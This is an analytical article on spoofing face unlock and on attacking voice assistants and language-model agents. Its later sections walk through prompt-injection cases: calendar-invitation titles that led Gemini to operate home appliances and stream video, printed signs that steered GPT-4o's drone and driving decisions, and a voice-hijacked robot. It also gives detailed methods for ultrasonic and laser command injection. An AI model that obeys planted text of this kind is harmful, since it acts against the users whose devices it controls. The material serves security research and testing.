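Gonzalez and Moles (2022), in *Facial Recognition Research*, traced how the software of a OnePlus 7 Pro decided whether a face was live and whether it matched the enrolled face. The phone's app first checked that the picture showed a whole, well-lit face with open eyes. It then calculated a liveness score, extracted the facial features, and asked the trusted execution environment to compare them with the enrolled face. Only the comparison ran inside that environment, so an attacker who controlled the operating system might be able to change the liveness result. The app also wrote details of each evaluation to the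 phone's log, which would help an attacker improve an artefact by testing it on their own phone.

### What different cameras can detect

A single colour camera can't measure depth, so the liveness model has to look for traces of paper or a screen. Raha and Chae (2025), in *Robust Face Liveness Detection for Biometric Authentication using Single Image*, trained a small network of about 170,000 weights to do this. They left some background around many of the faces, because the paper or screen showing a photograph also appears in the picture. On their own data, the average of the two error rates (fakes accepted and live people rejected) was 2.7%. But the test set contained only ten people, all recorded indoors in normal light with one type of tablet. An attacker can also hide the background. Google's Android instructions for phone makers, *Measure biometric unlock security*, tell testers to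 keep the photo's edges, the screen's frame and their own hands out of view.

Windows Hello, Microsoft's face sign-in for PCs, uses infrared cameras. These cameras light the face with infrared and record the reflection, so they also work in the dark. Most screens emit very little infrared, so a face shown on a screen looks dark to the camera. A printed face may still be visible, depending on the ink.

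Structured light, which Face ID uses, adds a depth measurement. A camera beside the dot projector measures how far each dot has shifted, *d*, and the distance *Z* follows from the same formula as for two cameras, *Z* = *f* · *B* / *d*. Suppose the projector and camera are 2.5 centimetres apart (*B*) and the focal length (*f*) is 600 pixels. The dots shift by 50 pixels on a nose 30 centimetres away, and by about 47 on cheeks 32 centimetres away. On a flat photo held squarely at 30 centimetres, they shift by 50 pixels everywhere. Bending the photo adds some depth but doesn't reproduce the shape of a nose.

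Parsons (2026), in *iPhone Duo gets facial unlock thanks to iOS 27.3 beta*, reports that a test version of Apple's software lets the iPhone Duo unlock with its front-facing camera. Apple says this is not Face ID, according to MobileSyrup's *iPhone Duo gets face unlock, but don't call it Face ID* (2026), so test results for Face ID do not apply to the Duo's face unlock.

### Strangers, artefacts and Android's classes

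The false match rate is the chance that a system accepts a randomly chosen stranger. Android calls it the false acceptance rate and sets it at 1 in 50,000. The spoof acceptance rate (SAR) is the chance that the system accepts an artefact that copies the owner:

SAR = (*S*₁ + *S*₂ + … + *S*_E) / (*U* · *E*) × 100%

Here *E* is the number of enrolled people, *U* the number of attempts against each, and *Sᵢ* the number of successes against person *i*. Google added this measure because the older error rates describe random inputs and do not account for an active attacker (Android Developers Blog, 2018).

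If a device allows five independent tries and has a false match rate of 1 in 50,000, a stranger gets in with probability 1 − (1 − 1/50,000)⁵, or about 0.01%. If its spoof acceptance rate is 20%, an attacker using an artefact gets in within five tries with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A maker who advertises only the false match rate leaves out this much larger risk.

In practice the tries are not independent. A rate of 20% could mean that the artefact always works for two owners out of ten and never for the other eight. Five tries would then still succeed against only 20% of owners, but those two owners would have no protection. Gonzalez and Moles found differences of this kind between the five people they tested. They suspected that the cause was the contrast of facial features in the camera image or unbalanced training data, but five people are too few to establish it. Testers should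 publish the success rate for each person as well as the average.

Android sorts biometric systems into three classes. Level A artefacts are the easier ones to make and Level B the harder ones.

| Class | SAR, all artefacts | SAR, Level A | SAR, Level B | What apps may use it for | Longest time before the PIN or password |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (strong) | 0 to 7% | Up to 7% | Up to 20% | Sign-in and releasing stored keys | 72 hours |
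| 2 (weak) | 7 to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 30% | Sign-in, but not releasing stored keys | 24 hours |
| 1 (convenience) | 20 to 30% | Up to 30% | Up to 40% | Nothing | 24 hours |

In every class, no single kind of artefact may succeed more than 40% of the time. Classes 2 and 3 also require a secure pipeline, in which even an attacker who controls the operating system cannot read the raw face data or insert false data.

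An artefact that just meets the 7% limit for Class 3 has a 30% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries. According to Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs*, critics wanted a limit closer to 1%, which would reduce that chance to about 5%.

The tester first deletes all stored faces and enrols a new one, then tries the artefact at many angles, finds the position where it works best, and measures the rate there. The test is valid only if the artefact can pass the matching with the liveness check switched off. This stops a maker from claiming success against a mask that doesn't resemble the enrolled person.

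The minimum is ten people with ten attempts each. If 7 of these 100 attempts succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 12%, so a phone can pass as Class 3 even if its true rate is well over the limit.

The procedure covers copies of the owner's face. It leaves out attacks with LEDs or calculated patterns, although according to Android, future research may well show that these work against depth cameras. The false match rate also doesn't account for an attacker who chooses a face that resembles many people. *Using "Master Faces" to Bypass Face-Recognition Authenticating Systems* (Schneier, 2021) quotes research in which fewer than ten generated "master faces" matched more than 40% of the population on three face recognition models. A printed master face would still have to pass the liveness check.

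### Photographs still open many phones

The British consumer organisation Which? has tested 208 phones since October 2022. A printed photo fooled 133 of them, or 64%, according to Which?'s *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data*. The share peaked in 2024. Samsung's Galaxy S25 failed, but the S26 passed.

TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) reports similar results from the Dutch Consumers' Association. A photo unlocked 92 (69%) of the 133 phones that the association had tested since June 2023 and that were still on sale. Three years earlier the figure was 43%, though the rise may partly reflect which models were on sale. Expensive phones failed too, including the €1,250 Samsung S25 Ultra and a €1,300 Oppo phone. Apple and Google were the only brands whose phones all passed. The British and Dutch results may overlap, because consumer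 organisations often share laboratory tests.

These counts show how many phone models a photo can unlock, but not how often it works on each one. In *Smartphones have face recognition that can be easily spoofed with 2D photo*, Which? suspects that the affected phones belong in Class 1, because photos fooled them easily and repeatedly. But a phone that a photo unlocks on most attempts would exceed even Class 1's 40% limit on the spoof acceptance rate. Makers have had to test this rate for Class 1 systems only since Android 13, and their tests may have been less strict than those of the consumer groups.

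If the phones are in Class 1, other apps can't use their face recognition to sign users in. Google told Which? that Google Wallet payments above £45 need a Class 3 unlock. A thief who opens the phone with a photo could still read messages and email, and could often use the email to reset other passwords.

Gonzalez and Moles used photos and masks in earlier tests on five Android phones with single colour cameras. They got past the face recognition on every phone for at least one of five subjects. They improved the photos by adjusting contrast, colour and background, which can make a flat face appear to the camera to have more depth.

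Coloured light can also make a liveness model accept a printed photo. In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) searched for colours that work, needing only the model's decisions and not its scores. The photos fooled the liveness model more than 96% of the time, and 88% also passed the picture-quality check and the matching. The test used a research system, not a product. In the team's survey, people in the industry worried more about simple, visible attacks like this one than about changes too small to see, which makes sense for an unattended door, where nobody is there to notice the attack.

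### A reflected face

Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, adapted a theatre illusion in which a sheet of glass reflects a hidden image towards the audience. They placed glass between a camera and a face so that the camera saw a second face mixed into the first. If the glass reflects a share *R* of the light, the camera records:

picture = (1 − *R*) · original face + *R* · reflected face

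The glass reflected only about 9%, so the second face had to be much brighter. The researchers tested the attack on five open-source matching models and three liveness models, two of which they had trained themselves. They did not test any phone, lock or structured-light camera.

The paper says that the attack defeats matching and liveness detection at once, but the liveness result is weak. All the original faces were pictures on a laptop screen, which a working liveness model should have rejected. Without reflection, the three models accepted 90 to 95% of them as live. With the strongest reflection they accepted 79.5 to 94.5%, so for two of the models the attack made rejection slightly more likely.

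In the matching tests, one model, ArcFace, accepted 32.75% of the attacked frames as a different person, but mostly as a third person who was in neither picture. Only 6.73% matched the reflected face, and the highest rate for any model was 9.3%. The threshold used also accepted 5% of strangers, 2,500 times Android's limit. The experiment shows that a mixture of two faces can cause a model to match the wrong person, but it is little evidence that anyone could open a phone this way.

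### Masks and closed eyes

In November 2017, soon after Apple released the iPhone X with Face ID, the Vietnamese security company Bkav said it had unlocked one with a mask. Its first video showed the phone opening but not how Bkav had enrolled the owner's face. The omission mattered because Face ID can update its stored data when someone enters the passcode after a near match, so doing this repeatedly with a mask might train the phone to accept it. Bkav denied doing this and released a second video, with a new mask, that included the enrolment.

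The second video answered part of the objection, but Bkav still showed only one owner and gave no success rate. The attack also required detailed measurements of the owner's face, so a few ordinary photos would not have been enough. No independent laboratory is known to have confirmed the result. To repeat the test convincingly, testers would need to enrol at least ten people, as Android's procedure requires, and never use the passcode after a failed attempt with the mask.

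At the 2019 Black Hat conference, Tencent researchers presented work on defeating Face ID's attention check, which is meant to stop anyone from unlocking a phone with its sleeping owner's face. Tencent's white paper, *Biometric Authentication Under Threat*, describes the check as one of several ways to test whether a face is live. Another, checking for blinking, stops a paper photo but not a video.

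According to iDrop News' *This Trick Could Let You Bypass Face ID*, researchers found that Face ID uses a flat image of the eye area when the user wears glasses, because it cannot measure depth reliably behind the lenses. They stuck tape on a pair of glasses to imitate open eyes and put them on a person playing an unconscious victim. The phone unlocked, as MacRumors' *Researchers Demonstrated Method for Bypassing Face ID on an 'Unconscious' Victim's iPhone* (2019) also reports.

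The matching worked correctly in this attack because the face was the owner's. The attacker needs the owner as well as the phone, and has to put the glasses on the owner without waking him. This rules out an ordinary thief, but not someone who has drugged the owner or lives with him.

### Live attackers who look like someone else

Adversarial glasses carry a pattern on the frame or lenses that makes the wearer's face match the victim's template more closely. Attackers compute the pattern with the same gradient methods they use to design stickers for road signs. In 2016, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University printed such glasses. Biometric Update's *CMU researchers develop glasses that dupe facial recognition* reports that their designs fooled the commercial service Face++ in 100% of tests. But the researchers ran those tests on digital pictures with the glasses edited in, much as MLSEC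 contestants later edited pictures of faces, so the figure does not measure how well the glasses would have worked when worn.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues instead mounted small infrared lights on a cap and calculated what position, size and brightness the spots of light on the face should have. They targeted FaceNet, a face recognition model whose weights they knew.

They report 100% success at avoiding recognition by lighting the face so strongly that the software could no longer locate its features. For impersonation they give a rate of over 70%, which is the share of cases in which the calculation found a suitable pattern of spots, not the share of people who passed a camera while wearing the cap. Wang, Liu and colleagues later built glasses with an infrared laser, partly because earlier physical attacks were conspicuous or unreliable in changing surroundings.

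*Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless* (Kang, 2021) describes a test by RealAI, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University. RealAI's team computed a pattern for the eye area from one photo of the victim, printed it and attached it to glasses. A tester wearing the glasses unlocked 19 Android phones and got past the face recognition in about a dozen apps. A less reliable second-hand account, BestHub's *RealAI Demonstrates 15‑Minute Adversarial Attack on Android Face‑Unlock Using Custom Glasses*, adds that an iPhone 11 did not unlock.

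All the phones had the same face enrolled, so the 19 successes do not show how well the attack would work on other victims. The test also needed a control, such as an ordinary photo of the victim's eyes on the same glasses. The attack pattern resembled those eyes, so some of the phones might have opened for the photo too, in which case the calculated changes contributed little. This is a real possibility because many Android phones in the consumer-group tests accepted a plain photo of the whole face.

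### Avoiding recognition with a phone screen

An attacker can also display an adversarial patch on his own phone. Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, computed patches for five volunteers, who held the phone near their mouths. The patches were meant to stop the system from recognising the volunteers, not to make them look like anyone in particular. The team had no access to the target's model and computed them on three open face recognition models:

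minimise the sum over *i* of cos(*fᵢ*(face with patch), *fᵢ*(face))

The cosine is near 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so a low value means the model no longer matches the face to the same person. An unnamed commercial camera gave the wrong identity in 56% of trials with one version of the patch and 48% with another. Patches from three earlier methods caused this error in 24 to 28% of trials. A plain black or white screen or a random pattern did not prevent recognition, so covering part of the face does not explain the result.

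The version that reached 56% uses smoothing, which keeps neighbouring pixels similar. According to the paper, smoothing is unnecessary on a screen and leaving it out improves transfer, but the smoothed patches did better on the camera. The test had only five volunteers, so the difference may be due to chance.

Against a door lock, this attack would mostly stop the person holding the phone from getting in. It would be more useful against a camera that looks for banned visitors, although a guard might notice someone holding a bright pattern in front of their face.

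### Disturbing the camera's electronics

In a second paper, *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) disturbed the front camera of an unmodified Samsung A26. A wire loop held close to the phone produced a field that interfered with the camera's timing and drew coloured vertical stripes across the picture. The researchers recorded faces shown on a laptop screen and ran the recordings through six open-source models and one commercial program, VeriLook. They did not test Samsung's face unlock.

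The table shows how often the models failed to match two pictures of the same person, at a threshold that lets in 0.1% of strangers.

| Model | Without interference | With interference |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 (open) | 0.66% | 100% |
| VeriLook (commercial) | 0% | 22% |
| GhostFaceNet (open) | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| SFace (open) | 6.1% | 8.12% |
| VGG-Face (open) | 5.2% | 7.58% |
| buffalo_l and antelopev2 (open) | 0% | 0% |

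The paper's headline figure of 100% comes only from DINOv3, a general image model not trained specifically for faces. The result for VeriLook matters more because customers use it. However, the method may misstate the effect on a real phone, because the researchers compared frames from the same recording with each other, while a phone compares a new picture with a template made during an undisturbed enrolment.

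Fitzsimmons and Czajka also report that up to 96% of the attacked faces matched someone else in a collection with 49 other people, at a threshold that lets in 5% of strangers. If the comparisons were independent, about 92% of faces would match at least one of those people without any attack (1 − 0.95⁴⁹). Without the same figure for unattacked pictures, the 96% is not evidence that the attack enables impersonation, and the attack is better suited to locking out an owner than to letting in a thief.

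### Replacing the camera or the template

An attacker who can send images directly to the recognition software doesn't need to show the camera a convincing artefact. In 2021, Omer Tsarfati of the security company CyberArk found that Windows Hello trusted external USB cameras. He built a device that presented itself as a camera and sent a stored infrared picture of the owner. Windows Hello relied on the infrared picture, so the colour picture sent with it did not have to show a face. Both the matching and the liveness check processed the stored picture as if it had come from a genuine sensor.

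Microsoft issued an update in July 2021 and pointed to Enhanced Sign-in Security, which accepts only trusted cameras and protects the face data from the rest of Windows. In a preliminary retest, CyberArk found that Enhanced Sign-in Security reduced the risk, but only on computers with suitable hardware. In April 2025, in response to another spoofing flaw, Microsoft also began to require that the colour camera detect a face. As a result, Windows Hello no longer worked in the dark.

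At Black Hat in August 2025, Tillmann Osswald and Baptiste David of the German security company ERNW demonstrated an attack on the face templates stored by Windows Hello. An attacker with administrator rights on a computer could decrypt the face database and replace another user's template with his own. Windows Hello then correctly matched the attacker's face and signed him in as the other user. Administrator rights already give an attacker extensive control of one computer, but the other user's account may also give access to company services elsewhere. Enhanced Sign-in Security blocks the attack, but many business computers did not support it.

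Android requires a secure pipeline because of these flaws. Testing only with masks held in front of a camera would not find them, and a better liveness model would not have prevented them.

### Fixes and retests

| Attack | Target | Goal | Known fix | Known retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo | Phones on sale | Impersonation | Some newer models reject photos; some makers give clearer warnings | Yes, consumer groups test new models |
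| Bkav's mask | iPhone X | Impersonation | None | No independent one |
| Taped glasses | iPhone with Face ID | Unlocking with the owner's own face | None | None |
| RealAI's glasses | 19 Android phones and some apps | Impersonation | None | None |
| False USB camera | Windows Hello | Impersonation | Update and Enhanced Sign-in Security | Yes, a preliminary one by CyberArk |
| Replaced template | Windows Hello | Impersonation | Enhanced Sign-in Security, where available | The researchers found that it blocks the attack |
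| Phone-screen patch | Unnamed commercial camera | Avoiding recognition | None; the team informed the maker | None |
| Infrared lights | FaceNet, a research model | Both | None | None |
| Coloured light | Research system | Impersonation | None | None |
| Reflected face | Open-source models | Impersonation | None | None |
| Electromagnetic interference | Samsung camera with six open models and one commercial program | Avoiding recognition | None; the researchers recommend models trained with a method called ArcFace | None |

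The ArcFace recommendation is based on two models that resisted the interference completely. GhostFaceNet uses the same training method but did not fully resist the interference, which the researchers attribute to its small size. Phones and locks often need small models, so the recommendation may help these devices least.

Warnings are a weak substitute for a fix, and Biometric Update's *Many smartphones don't detect face biometrics spoofs or properly warn consumers* reports that many Android phones don't even give them. The consumer groups' results also concern successive models. The Galaxy S26 rejects a photo, but this doesn't help S25 owners unless Samsung can improve the older phone with an update and someone tests it again.

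None of the product tests above involved a door lock. The spoof acceptance rate matters even more for locks, because an attacker can come back. If a lock allows five tries a night and an artefact has an independent 20% chance of success on each try, it has a 96% chance of opening the door within three nights.

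## Testing devices that obey speech or written text

An attacker may still be able to open a smart lock that rejects every photograph by getting a command to a voice assistant linked to it. The attacker may inject a signal that the microphone records as speech, alter a recording so that the speech recogniser transcribes the wrong words, or plant text that a language model follows as if its user had said it. Each attack needs a different fix, so a tester has to identify which part of the device failed.

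### Ultrasound that a microphone records as speech

People hear sounds up to about 20 kHz, and a phone filters out anything higher before the recording reaches the speech recogniser. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, showed that ultrasound can still carry a spoken command past this filter, because microphones and amplifiers are not perfectly linear. If *s*ᵢₙ is the incoming sound, the electrical signal is roughly:

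*s*ₒᵤₜ = *A* · *s*ᵢₙ + *B* · *s*ᵢₙ²

A perfectly linear circuit would have only the first term. The attacker takes a recorded command *m*(*t*) and makes the strength of an ultrasonic tone of frequency *f* rise and fall with it:

*s*ᵢₙ = (1 + *m*(*t*)) · cos(2π*f**t*)

If *f* is high enough, all of this sound lies above 20 kHz and nobody hears it. Squaring it gives:

*s*ᵢₙ² = ½(1 + *m*)² + ½(1 + *m*)² · cos(4π*f**t*)

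The last part lies around twice the ultrasonic frequency, so the filter removes it together with the original tone. The first part equals ½ + *m* + ½*m*², which contains the command *m* at its normal, audible frequencies. The filter does not stop the command, because the microphone has already turned it into an ordinary voice signal before the filter acts.

The leftover ½*m*² is distortion. If *m* is a pure 400 Hz tone, the distortion adds an 800 Hz tone a quarter as strong. Halving *m* halves the voice but quarters this distortion, so a stronger signal is not always easier to recognise. On one tablet, Zhang's team found that the distortion was stronger than the voice at some ultrasonic frequencies, and the recogniser failed at those frequencies.

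The team tested 16 types of device with seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now and Alexa, and counted an attack as successful only if the device recognised every word correctly. Nearly all the devices accepted silent commands. The attack worked from up to 175 centimetres away on an iPhone 4s and 165 centimetres on an Amazon Echo, but some phones responded only within 10 centimetres. An iPhone 6 Plus responded to the wake word from 2 centimetres away but recognised no commands. The attack also operated the navigation system in an Audi Q3 from 10 centimetres away.

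These distances came from laboratory equipment pointed at each device's most responsive microphone. A portable version built around a phone reached 27 centimetres. An Apple Watch obeyed a silent command to switch on airplane mode every time in office noise, but only 30% of the time in simulated street noise.

Later ultrasonic attacks worked from farther away. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023), a survey, describes SurfingAttack, which sends the ultrasound through a solid such as a table top and worked from 30 feet (about 9 metres). *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) tested Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant and two Chinese assistants, and reports ranges of more than 4 metres in four scenarios. Range here means the distance within which at least half of the attempts succeed, so part of the improvement over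 2017 may come from a looser definition. Ultrasonic commands still worked on major assistants eight years after the first demonstration.

Manufacturers can fit microphones that respond less to ultrasound, but this doesn't protect devices already sold. Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish ultrasonic commands from normal speech by their distortion. It correctly classified all 14 test recordings, seven of each kind. With only seven attacks tested, its true detection rate could be as low as 65% (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). EarArray detects ultrasonic commands by comparing the sound at a device's microphones, because ultrasound weakens faster with distance than audible speech does.

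*SUAD* (2025) describes an active defence in which the phone continuously emits its own ultrasound, which mixes with the attacker's signal in the microphone and garbles the hidden words. The defence blocked more than 98% of attempts with each of three ultrasonic attacks, including DolphinAttack, and did not interfere with normal spoken commands.

### Laser light that a microphone records as sound

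A phone's microphone contains a thin membrane that moves with sound and a chip that turns this movement into a voltage. Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) found in *Light Commands* that both parts also respond to light. If a laser's brightness follows the sound wave of a spoken command, the microphone outputs the signal for that command.

To find out why microphones respond to laser light, the researchers opened one and aimed the laser at one part at a time. The chip gave the strongest signal, because light produces a current in it. Covering the chip with opaque resin removed that signal, but this is only a partial fix because light on the membrane still produced a signal, probably by making the membrane vibrate.

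The team attacked 17 devices and required each one to recognise every test command three times in a row. With a 60-milliwatt laser, every device obeyed from at least 5 metres. With 5 milliwatts, the legal limit for a laser pointer in the United States, a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus obeyed from the far end of a 110-metre corridor, the longest available. Phones were harder to attack, with ranges of 5 to 10 metres at 60 milliwatts.

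A device's acceptance of commands can fall sharply over a few metres. A Google Home Mini accepted 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres, 27 of 40 at 25 metres and none at 27 metres. A tester who tries only one distance could easily conclude that a device is completely vulnerable or completely safe.

A laser needs a clear line of sight to the microphone, but it can pass through glass, which blocks much of an ultrasonic attack. From a bell tower 75 metres away, the team sent a command through a closed double-glazed window to a Google Home on a fourth-floor windowsill. They worked at night and used a telescope, a large lens and a steady mount, and a passer-by with only a laser pointer would find it very hard to aim at the microphone.

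Each device had several microphones, but the laser hit only one of them. Real speech reaches all of them, so a device could reject a command that only one microphone picks up. An attacker might get around this check with a wider beam. The tests date from 2019 and do not show how speakers on sale today would respond.

### Audio computed to mislead the recogniser

In ultrasound and laser attacks, which are forms of sensor spoofing, the speech recogniser receives a real spoken command and transcribes it correctly. In an adversarial example for speech, the attacker instead makes small changes to an ordinary recording, such as music or a harmless sentence, so that the recogniser transcribes it as words the attacker chose. The attacker calculates these changes in the same way as for a targeted attack on an image, with sound samples in place of pixels. People nearby still hear the original recording.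 In a related older attack, researchers distorted commands until people could no longer understand them but recognisers still could. Those commands were audible, so someone in the room might notice a strange noise.

A microphone that blocks ultrasound would not stop either kind of audio, because both are audible. Retraining the recogniser to resist small changes would not stop a laser attack, because the laser delivers the command as clear speech. The recogniser still affects how easy a laser attack is. On Facebook's Portal Mini, Sugawara and colleagues needed six times as much laser power for Facebook's assistant as for Alexa, although they aimed at the same microphone for both.

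### Why a language model adds a weakness

An older voice assistant turns speech into text and compares it with a set of predefined commands. If it reads out a calendar entry, it treats the entry only as data to be spoken. An assistant built on a large language model combines its developer's instructions, the user's request and the calendar entry into one sequence of text and computes the most suitable continuation. The model has learned to give some parts more weight than others, but this does not strictly prevent it from following words in the calendar entry as an instruction.

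Models that also process images have the same problem with written signs. Separate parts of the network convert the picture and the text into the same kind of numbers, which the language model then processes together. A sign in the picture can therefore influence the answer much as a typed sentence would. Such signs could also affect an assistant in smart glasses, which may read whatever its wearer looks at.

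Researchers call an attack indirect prompt injection when the harmful text comes from a document or scene rather than the user. The attacker doesn't need to compute gradients or imitate anyone's voice, and an ordinary sentence may be enough. The damage depends on what the device lets the model do.

### Calendar invitations that opened a window

Google's Gemini assistant can read a user's calendar and operate lights, heating and other appliances. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) took control of the appliances by sending the victim a calendar invitation with instructions for Gemini in its title. They needed only the victim's email address.

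Gemini already had a barrier against this. A central language model receives the user's request and calls separate programs, known as agents, for tasks such as reading the calendar or controlling devices in the home. The agents cannot call one another or see one another's data. But each agent returns its results to the central model, which can call all of them.

The attack worked in these steps:

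1. The user asked Gemini about upcoming events.
2. The calendar agent returned the events, including the title of the attacker's invitation.
3. The title imitated the end of the calendar data and the start of new instructions. These told the central model to wait for a common polite word from the user and then operate an appliance.
4. The user thanked Gemini, and the central model called the home agent.

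The delay mattered because it moved the harmful action to a later turn, when the calendar agent had finished its work. This let the researchers open a window, switch on a boiler and turn on the lights in an apartment. On Android phones, Gemini could also start other apps, and one invitation made it join a Zoom meeting and stream video of the user.

The researchers used only their own accounts and filmed the attacks. They list 14 scenarios, but one repeats another researcher's earlier result, and a second, a worm that spreads by email, is only described as something attackers could build. The paper gives no success rate for any of them. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which breaks the Zoom attack into stages, notes that the planted text takes effect only if Gemini retrieves it from the calendar, which is not guaranteed. The victim's calendar may also be set to add invitations only from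 known senders, though this would not stop a colleague or a former partner.

Nassi and colleagues informed Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to fix the problem. In its statement, Google says that it now requires users to confirm a wider range of sensitive actions (including device control), handles suspicious links more strictly, and uses a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. It says that it reran the original attacks and many variations, but gives no figures. Google also calls the attack scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them on a working product.

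Using their own scoring system, the researchers rated 73% of the threats as high to critical before any fixes, and none above medium with the defences they recommend. The lower ratings assume that an attacker would then need expert knowledge, a cluster of powerful processors and months of work. The fall in risk is an estimate, because the researchers did not test it by attacking the repaired assistant.

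### Printed signs that give a drone or robot car orders

An attacker can also place the text in front of a camera. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs that change the decisions of models that process both images and text. The model reads these signs correctly but makes the mistake of acting on their text, whereas stickers on a traffic sign are meant to make a model misread it.

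Simple orders did not always work. A sign reading "Proceed" failed to make a driving model ignore pedestrians in one colour scheme but succeeded in another. The team therefore searched for a combination *π* of wording and colours that worked on as many training images as possible:

maximise Σ 𝟙[*f*(*p*, *g*(*Iᵢ*, *π*)) = *yᵢ*]

The function *g* adds the sign to image *Iᵢ*, *p* is the developer's instruction to the model *f*, and *yᵢ* is the attacker's chosen answer. The indicator 𝟙 is 1 when the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise. In the first stage, another language model proposed short phrases and used the results to propose more, until it had a list of ten. In the second stage, a program tried random combinations of phrase and colours, kept the best, and made similar combinations more likely in the next round.

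This is a black-box attack, since the team used only the model's answers. But it assumes that the attacker can query the same model beforehand and knows the developer's instruction to it.

The targets were GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model with public weights. The first task was to choose a safe roof for a drone's emergency landing. The second used CloudTrack, a program that lets a drone search for a vehicle from a description, and the third used DriveLM, a research system for driving. The table shows how often the models gave the answer the attacker wanted, both on images not used in the attack's search and on photographs taken by a small robot car.

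| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a vehicle (CloudTrack) | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving (DriveLM) | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the obstacle | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

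InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even when no sign was present, so its success rates overstate the sign's effect. In the driving task, the sign raised the rate by only about 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues report a headline figure of 95.5% for CloudTrack, but their detailed results for the images used in the search show 92.0% and 92.5%.

Wording mattered more than colour. In the landing task with GPT-4o, the full method succeeded on 72.8% of the images used in the search. Good wording in plain black and white succeeded on 25.5%, and poorly chosen wording in optimised colours succeeded on 6.3%. A sign designed for a single image succeeded 84.4% of the time on that image but 48.4% on new ones, for the same reason that a sticker computed from one viewpoint tends to fail from others.

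The landing test also included complete simulated flights, in which the drone's view changed as it moved. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed on the cluttered roof in 92% of runs with a sign. No real drone flew in these experiments.

The team put a second small vehicle in the robot car's path, so the correct decision was to stop. They printed the signs, photographed the scene with the car's camera under different lighting and from different positions, and recorded whether the model decided to proceed. The percentages therefore count decisions on photographs, not collisions. In one answer, GPT-4o recognised the obstacle and the danger of a crash but decided to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe.

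The comparison photographs had no sign. A sign of the same size and colours with an irrelevant message would have been a better control, because it would have separated the effect of the words from the effect of covering part of the scene.

These results do not show that cars on sale are vulnerable. None of the tests involved a production car, and the robot had no separate emergency braking that might have overridden the model. A general model that answers questions about photographs also differs from a network trained to drive. But a maker who lets such a model choose a vehicle's actions has good reason to repeat the experiment with the whole vehicle, including tests in motion and harmless signs as controls.

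### A robot taken over by voice

At the GEEKCON hacker event in Shanghai in 2025, Qu Shipei and Xu Zikai of the security group DARKNAVY took control of a humanoid robot by speaking to it. Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) reports that the robot was made by the Chinese company Unitree, cost about 100,000 yuan ($14,200) and was connected to the internet. The researchers used a flaw in its built-in agent, the language-model program that turns requests into actions. The robot then infected a second, offline robot in less than three minutes. Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*, which reposts press reports, adds that the researchers then gave a hostile command. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* also reports that compromised robots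 spread the attack.

These brief second-hand accounts omit the most important technical step, which is how a spoken sentence gave an attacker full control of the robot. A language model can produce text and request actions that its developers have made available. The model was apparently the way in, but some other software must also have carried out a request that it should have refused. The agent may have had far too many permissions, or it may have passed text to a program with an ordinary flaw.

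Infecting the second robot probably depended even less on a language model. The first robot reached it by short-range wireless, and none of the accounts mentions speech between the two. Fanatical Futurist identifies the link as NFC, the technology used for contactless payments. NFC normally works over a few centimetres, so the robots would have had to be almost touching. The link may have been another wireless system that the article mistook for NFC.

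Robots like these can infect each other through a separate flaw that involves no language model. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes UniPwn, which Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that September. It affects two four-legged and two humanoid Unitree models. An attacker within Bluetooth range can gain complete control through the function that connects the robot to Wi-Fi, and an infected robot can automatically attack others nearby. The reports do not link UniPwn to the GEEKCON demonstration.

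NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, classifies a flaw in this Wi-Fi function as command injection, meaning that the robot runs part of a text setting as a command. In prompt injection, data also acts as an instruction. A programmer can repair command injection by passing the setting to the system strictly as data, but a language model has no equally strict boundary between data and instructions.

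A tester can separate the model's contribution from that of the surrounding software by recording the request the model sends and then sending the same request without the model. If this also gives full control, the maker has to repair the software that accepted the request, because retraining the model would only block one way of reaching that software.

### Checks between a command and an action

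Phones try to recognise their owner's voice, but in the published tests this gave little protection. Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice, and 35 of 89 other synthetic voices (39%) could then activate it. Android requires face recognition to accept at most one stranger in 50,000. Synthetic voices may resemble each other more than human voices do. However, Sugawara and colleagues trained three phones and a tablet on a real woman's voice and found a match for each device among 18 synthetic voices.

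The phones also checked the voice only during the wake word, so after a matching "Hey Siri" or "OK Google", a different person could speak the command. The smart speakers in the 2019 tests had no voice authentication. They refused purchases by people with unknown voices but let them unlock doors.

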